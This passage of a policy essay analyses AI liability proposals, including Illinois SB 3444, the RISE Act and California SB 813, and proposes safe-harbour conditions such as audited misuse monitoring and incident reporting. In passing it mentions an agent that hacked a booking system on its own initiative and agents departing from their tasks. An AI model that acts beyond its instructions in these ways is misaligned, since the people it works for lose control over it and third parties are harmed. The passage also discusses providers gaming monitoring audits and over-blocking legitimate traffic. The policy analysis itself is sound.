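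Investors are poorly placed to correct this. *Short-Changing Compliance* argues that executives paid in shares have a systematic reason to underspend on compliance programmes, because the programmes pay off over many years and the executives expect to sell their shares sooner. Companies disclose so little about these programmes that investors struggle to value them. Executives also have reason not to disclose more, since doing so could reveal unwelcome information about the business.

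Regulators can supply some of the missing incentive, since a provider that does too little about systemic risks could be fined under the EU's AI Act. In the example, this works like the rule that excuses adequate monitoring, except that the provider faces a regulator's fine instead of a victim's claim. But the threat of a fine gives nobody much reason to look for fake invoices, and it gives smaller providers and relay services little reason to look for any misuse.

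A company's reputation can also suffer because it looked for misuse. The Tumbler Ridge survivors allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). A chatbot company with no reviewers could not have faced that accusation. It might have been accused of having no reviewers, but that would make a less memorable headline and, under most of the liability rules in the example, a weaker claim.

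## Safe-harbour proposals and the conditions that would reward safety work

Legislators can counter a rule that discourages monitoring by protecting providers from liability in return for safety work, and American politicians have proposed several such safe harbours since 2025. A safe harbour works only if providers face a liability they want to avoid, its conditions call for actual safety work, not just documents, and providers don't lose their protection when they find misuse. None of the proposals so far meets all three requirements.

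### The White House framework

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendation has no conditions, so a provider that had never looked for misuse would get the same protection as one that had investigated it thoroughly.

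It is hard to tell how much liability this would remove. Most American negligence and product liability law is state law, so on a broad reading few claims over a customer's misuse would remain. But the framework would also let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, and negligence law is among the most general. The word "penalize" might cover only fines, or damages as well. The law firm Alston & Bird also finds it unclear what the administration means to preempt. Proskauer's briefing *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position* notes that Section 230 stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of other people's content, while this proposal would limit state penalties for third parties' unlawful conduct. The proposal could therefore protect a provider whose model wrote a hacker's commands, which Section 230 might not.

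The recommendation could also weaken state laws that require monitoring. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, expects a specific duty to survive, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols, because a company that ignores it has broken a rule about its own product. If the duty is to keep monitoring, or to adapt safeguards as users change their behaviour, a developer can more easily argue that the state is penalising it for what users did. States might then avoid writing such duties, which would hurt API safety in particular because Anthropic caught the espionage group through sustained monitoring.

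The protection applies only if a third party acted unlawfully. The Australian who wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class seems to have done nothing illegal, so a provider whose model hacked the booking system on its own would still be exposed to liability.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, has nearly the opposite gap. The reporter Camryn Cutinello described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes the company's support as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one.

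The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would free developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack on a power grid would fit the second category if an agent carried it out on its own initiative, but not if a hacker directed every step. The espionage group would be a borderline case because its members approved the move from one stage to the next.

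Negligence law readily compensates death and property damage, so the bill would remove existing liability for the largest disasters. It would leave the law unchanged for everything below the threshold, including the fake invoices for which victims seldom have a claim.

In return, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol summarises how the developer tests its models, when it considers a risk serious, how it protects the model from theft and, if it deploys the model itself, how it will monitor for critical harm and respond. The developer sets its own thresholds, may redact proprietary information, and needs nobody's approval. It must have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this condition would protect a company that published a monitoring plan and abandoned it after release, unless a court found that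 the company had caused the harm recklessly.

Developers with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements of the EU's Code of Practice, or by giving a US federal agency access to their models for testing. Both routes take more work than publishing a document. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025, so Illinois would be rewarding them for a promise they had already made.

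According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May and has taken no action on it since. Illinois then adopted a different law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed, as the Daily Herald reported. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, SB 315 requires annual third-party audits and safety reports from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, with the audits starting in 2028. The law does not give victims a right to sue or protect developers from lawsuits.

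### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), covers a narrower set of harms. It would make an AI developer immune from claims over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an accountant, uses the product to serve a client. The injured client could still sue the professional. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) presents this as the reason the bill does not grant blanket immunity.

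Its publication duties are stricter than those in Illinois. A developer would have to release a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the product receives. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. It would lose immunity if a missed update caused harm, and would have no immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct.

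A developer that discovers a fault therefore only has to make an update, which is sensible. But the 30 days never start for a developer that finds no faults because it never looks for them. No official would check compliance in advance, so it would first be tested in court.

The RISE Act would have little bearing on criminal misuse, because it covers AI used by professionals serving clients. The model provider could be immune if an accountant's agent filed a wrong tax return, but the Act would not apply if a fraudster's agent emptied the same client's account. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction in June 2025.

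### California's SB 813, from full defence to evidence

California considered a much bigger reward but enacted almost none of it. Under the March 2025 version of the proposal, a private organisation designated by the state's attorney general could have certified an AI model. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage unless the developer's misconduct was intentional, so even a reckless developer would have been protected.

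The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that immunity removes a company's reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. It also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

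By May the defence had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Victims already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have added less than it seems to. It would probably have mainly stopped juries from inferring carelessness from the accident itself, an inference Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow when a model plainly malfunctions.

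The successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was dropped too. The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. An auditor may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result.

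A judge could probably have admitted a good audit as evidence of care without this law, so the law adds little legal protection for a provider that commissions one. A bad audit may also help the other side in a lawsuit. The law may be more useful for creating auditors and standards, which a later statute could tie to a stronger reward. The software industry group BSA warned that the standards could diverge from international ones and leave providers paying for several different audits.

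### Defences for following a security standard

Some states already reward companies for following a recognised standard, though for a different kind of harm. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against claims that its poor security led to a data breach. To qualify, the company must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the company's size and resources. Connecticut's law protects compliant companies only from punitive damages, and not if they were grossly negligent.

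Under Utah's 2021 version, a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach because of that threat. But a risk assessment aimed at improving security does not count as actual notice, so a firm does not lose the defence just by looking for weaknesses.

Companies want the defence these laws offer because people whose data leaks do sue. The laws also require a working programme, not only a published one. Their weakness is that nobody checks the programme until after a breach, when the company's lawyers assemble the evidence. A model provider could use such a defence if hackers stole its customers' conversations, but not if a customer's agent stole from a third party.

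| Measure | What it lifts | What the company must do | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | State penalties for third parties' unlawful conduct | Nothing | Nobody | Recommendation to Congress |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Liability for the largest disasters | Publish a protocol and a report; avoid recklessness | Nobody, unless it chooses federal testing or the EU code | Back in committee since May |
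| RISE Act | Liability for errors in professional work | Publish and update documents; avoid recklessness | A court, afterwards | No action since June 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing; an audit is evidence | Nothing; audits are voluntary | Auditors designated by the state | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 |
| Ohio and Utah security laws | Data-breach claims | Run a security programme that follows a recognised framework | A court, afterwards | In force |

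### The federal bills that would add liability

Congress spent much of 2026 moving away from the White House position. In June, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were pairing preemption with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the June draft, published a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

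The SAFE AI Act followed in November, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. They compare it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which is less prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

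The CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts include liability provisions, which most of the safe-harbour proposals lack. Both seem to fit an agent that departs from its task better than one that does exactly what a criminal wants, since an action the operator intended may not count as "unintended". If Congress added this liability without protecting providers that monitor, it could reproduce Arlen's problem, in which a company that looks for wrongdoing makes itself easier to sue. Approval before release would not solve that problem, because the regulator would have to decide before seeing how the provider handles suspicious accounts after release.

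None of these proposals is law, and passage looks slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found no AI bill that had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also override some state laws. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have to report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases harder to stop than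 they are now.

### Liability first, then protection

The section 512 safe harbour in American copyright law lost most of its incentive for access providers once the Supreme Court removed the liability it protected them from. A safe harbour for model providers would have the same defect wherever victims have no claim. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, a safe harbour that lifted all liability from a provider that monitors would make monitoring worthwhile once a victim's chance of winning exceeded one in ten. Without the safe harbour, that chance would have to exceed one in six. For fake invoices and other purely financial losses, the chance is probably below both figures today. A legislature that wants providers to monitor for fraud therefore has to create a claim for financial loss before it offers a safe harbour. Victims of physical harm, including death, already have a claim, so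 a legislature could start with the safe harbour there.

A safe harbour should also leave the victim somebody to sue. The RISE Act does this by leaving the professional liable. SB 3444 does not do this for autonomous agents, because it protects the developer when no human was meaningfully involved. A better rule would protect a provider against claims over misuse, where an operator chose the harm, and leave it liable under ordinary law when its own model broke into something that no operator had chosen to attack. Courts would still have to decide mixed cases, such as an operator who told an agent to get a result by any means.

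### Monitoring to an audited standard

Monitoring is the condition most relevant to harmful projects spread over many requests to one provider, such as the espionage campaign. An auditor can learn little about how well monitoring works from a provider's policies or published descriptions, but could test it by opening ordinary accounts and sending simulated misuse through them. If the provider caught 120 of 200 planted attempts, the auditor could estimate that it catches between about 53% and 67% of attempts of that kind. Real attackers will try methods the auditor didn't think of, and the provider would probably catch a smaller share of those.

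The same audit should also plant legitimate traffic that looks suspicious, such as an authorised security test, and count how often the provider blocks it. Otherwise, a provider could pass by refusing anything doubtful, which would block its customers' legitimate work.

Providers could game such an audit by recognising the auditor's accounts, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. They could also choose a lenient auditor. California's law and Anthropic's draft both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a provider unhappy with one year's result can hire someone else the next. A public agency that assigned auditors and collected their fees would remove this pressure on auditors to be lenient. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so federal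 officials may soon have to make decisions about auditors.

### Acting on findings within a set time

A provider that finds misuse and does nothing should lose protection for that misuse, or its monitoring is of little use. But a broader penalty could discourage monitoring. In the running example, monitoring costs $10 million and leaves 40 incidents, of which the provider flagged 10 but failed to stop them in time. Suppose a victim has a 15% chance of winning and, for simplicity, that monitoring doesn't change it. Without monitoring, the provider expects to pay $15 million. If it monitors and loses protection only for the 10 incidents it flagged, its expected total cost falls to $11.5 million. If one missed deadline removed protection for all 40, the total would be $16 million, and the provider would save money by not monitoring. The EU's host exemption already works item by item, and a safe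 harbour for model providers should too.

The time allowed to act should depend on the harm. A live break-in needs action within hours, while a batch of doubtful invoices can wait a few days for a human reviewer. Investigators should be able to keep watching an attacker if they record why and tell the authorities.

A provider could avoid starting the deadline by leaving an alert in a queue or labelling it uncertain. The deadline should therefore run from when an alert exceeds a score set by the audited standard, not from when a reviewer decides that the alert is serious. A provider could also close an account and let the same person open another, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the required action has to include reasonable steps to keep that person out.

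Under some proposals, a provider could be liable only after an outsider complains. In *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (James Madison Institute, 2025), Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute would treat a provider as the author of an invented libel only if the user did not prompt it, the victim shows actual harm, and the provider failed to act reasonably after a notice identifying the exact prompt and output. These conditions protect providers from trick prompts and let them correct mistakes. They would rarely help someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, because the target of an agent's article sees the output but never the prompt. They also give a provider no reason to look for libel before anyone complains.

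### Knowing who the operator is

Hua and Spier's model suggests that provider liability matters most when the customer can't be made to pay, and a customer nobody can find is the clearest case. Safe-harbour protection could therefore depend on whether the provider can name the operator when a court orders it to. Naming the operator gives the victim someone else to sue, which weakens the case for making the provider pay. A provider that couldn't name the operator would face the claim itself.

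This would put pressure on arrangements that currently hide operators. An agent developer with thousands of users behind one API account could attach a stable code to each user's requests and keep the names itself. The model provider would hold only the codes but could point a court to the developer, whose contract would oblige it to answer. Relay services and cloud resellers could do the same. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, suggests a way to divide responsibility along such a chain. It would make a company that deploys an AI system liable as if it were the developer if the company substantially changed the product, or if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the product contrary to the warranty.

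Serious criminal groups can defeat simple checks with stolen cards and borrowed identities. Strict checks would shut out people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents or people hiding from violent former partners. A statute should not require a passport to book a restaurant. Verified identity makes more sense as a condition for large volumes of traffic, or for tools that move money or scan other people's computers. For other uses, a payment record should be enough.

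### Warnings between providers

Of these conditions, only sharing warnings helps when an operator divides a break-in among several companies. But companies currently have reason not to want warnings, because receiving one could count as knowledge of wrongdoing. A statute could follow Utah's treatment of risk assessments and provide that a warning from another provider is not by itself such knowledge. The recipient would have to check its own traffic within the set time, and anything it confirmed would count as its own finding.

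If the law only required providers to share warnings, they could comply by sending thousands of low-grade alerts, which would bury the useful ones and leave competitors to sort through them. The auditor should therefore measure how many of a provider's warnings turned out to be right. A false warning could cut an innocent customer off from every major model. To limit that damage, providers should share technical details, such as the addresses and code an attacker uses, before they share names. A provider that reverses a ban on appeal should have to tell everyone it warned. Providers that agree on whom to exclude also risk breaking competition law, so the statute would need to say what information they may exchange.

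### Reporting incidents

Reports to a regulator help with harms that no single victim can trace, and with failures inside the company. But a company deciding whether to report that it lost control of an agent will think about how a plaintiff might use the report.

American evidence law offers a partial model for a safe harbour. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs afterwards, because that would discourage repairs. The judges in Hamm, by contrast, treated a clinic's repair of its chatbot as evidence that it could have controlled the chatbot earlier. A safe harbour could extend the federal rule to prompt incident reports. A plaintiff couldn't use the report as an admission but could still obtain the logs behind it, so that a company couldn't shield damaging facts by reporting them.

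Companies would probably game a safe harbour for self-reporting as they did the Environmental Protection Agency's policy, by reporting mostly minor violations. A reporting duty that begins at $1 billion in losses or 50 casualties has the opposite problem, because it would miss nearly all incidents. A lower threshold based on the type of event, such as an agent entering a computer without permission, would be harder for companies to dispute than one based on the size of the loss. Short deadlines for a first notice, like the 72 hours in Anthropic's draft, make sense if the company can correct the notice later.

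### Losing protection for recklessness

SB 3444 and the RISE Act both exclude reckless conduct from protection, as any safe harbour should. But recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a provider that has arranged not to know about a risk can deny having ignored it. On its own, the exclusion mostly affects companies that looked for risks, found them and failed to act.

The statute could fix this by listing conduct that counts as reckless whatever the company knew: switching off monitoring that the standard requires, continuing to sell after repeated failed audits, or serving an account after confirming that it belongs to an attacker. Companies might respond by keeping bad news from executives, so a trained reviewer's conclusions should count as the company's knowledge. That rule would matter if, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, OpenAI's investigators recommended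 calling the police and others overruled them.

### Small providers and open-weight models

A monitoring programme has fixed costs. Suppose a provider a tenth the size of the one in the example has 10 incidents a year and would have to buy the same $10 million programme. Even if it stopped six of them, society would spend $10 million to save $6 million. A small provider also can't absorb the losses from misinterpreting a vague standard. Texas's 2025 security law deals with this by scaling its requirements to firm size, so a business with fewer than 20 employees needs little more than password rules and staff training.

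Headcount is a poor measure of danger for AI. A company of ten people can sell access to a powerful model, and attackers will look for the provider with the weakest checks. The standard should depend on what the model can do and what tools come with it, and small firms could meet it by buying monitoring from a shared service. SB 315's threshold of $500 million in revenue and SB 3444's threshold of $100 million in computing costs would both leave out a small firm that sells access to another company's powerful model.

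Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't meet most of these conditions because they don't see the traffic, can't close accounts and don't know who the operators are. SB 3444 requires a monitoring plan only where the developer itself deploys the model, so a developer could get the same immunity with less work by releasing only the weights, which would reward a form of release it can't monitor.

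Without safe-harbour protection, open-weight developers could still release models but would face ordinary negligence law, under which a court could ask whether they tested the model for dangerous abilities, trained it to refuse harmful requests and considered a staged release. A separate, narrower safe harbour could require the same steps. A company that runs an open model on its own servers for paying customers can monitor its use as other providers do, and should have to meet the same conditions as they do.

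### Privacy and what the records are for

Every monitoring condition pushes providers to keep more of their customers' text, most of it from people who have done nothing wrong. A safe harbour that simply required long retention would also drive away business customers, who made Anthropic back away from 30-day retention. A provider could instead score requests as they arrive, store only the conversations that raise a serious alert, and delete them if a reviewer finds nothing. That would still miss harmful projects carried out slowly through innocent-looking requests, so providers of the most capable models may need to keep everyone's conversations for a short time.

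For other customers, the agent developer could keep the full log while the provider kept only a hash of each exchange, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the text. In a dispute, the developer would produce the log and the court could check it against the hashes. A dishonest developer could delete the log but not alter it unnoticed, and a court could treat the deletion as evidence against the developer. The statute should also bar providers from using safety records for advertising or training, because they would otherwise benefit commercially from the duty to keep them.

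### The losses that remain

Even a provider that met every condition would miss some misuse. In the running example, 40 incidents a year get through, and a safe harbour could leave their victims uncompensated whenever the operator had no money. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability and conditional immunity with a third approach, in which a no-fault fund pays people harmed by agents.

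A fund suits victims who can't tell which model an agent used, since they would only have to prove that an agent had harmed them. Even that could be hard to prove when a person might have written the message, and fraudsters would file false claims. Financing the fund through a flat levy on API sales would charge careful and careless providers at the same rate. If the levy rose with the share of planted attempts that a provider missed, the provider would still have a reason to improve after passing the audit.
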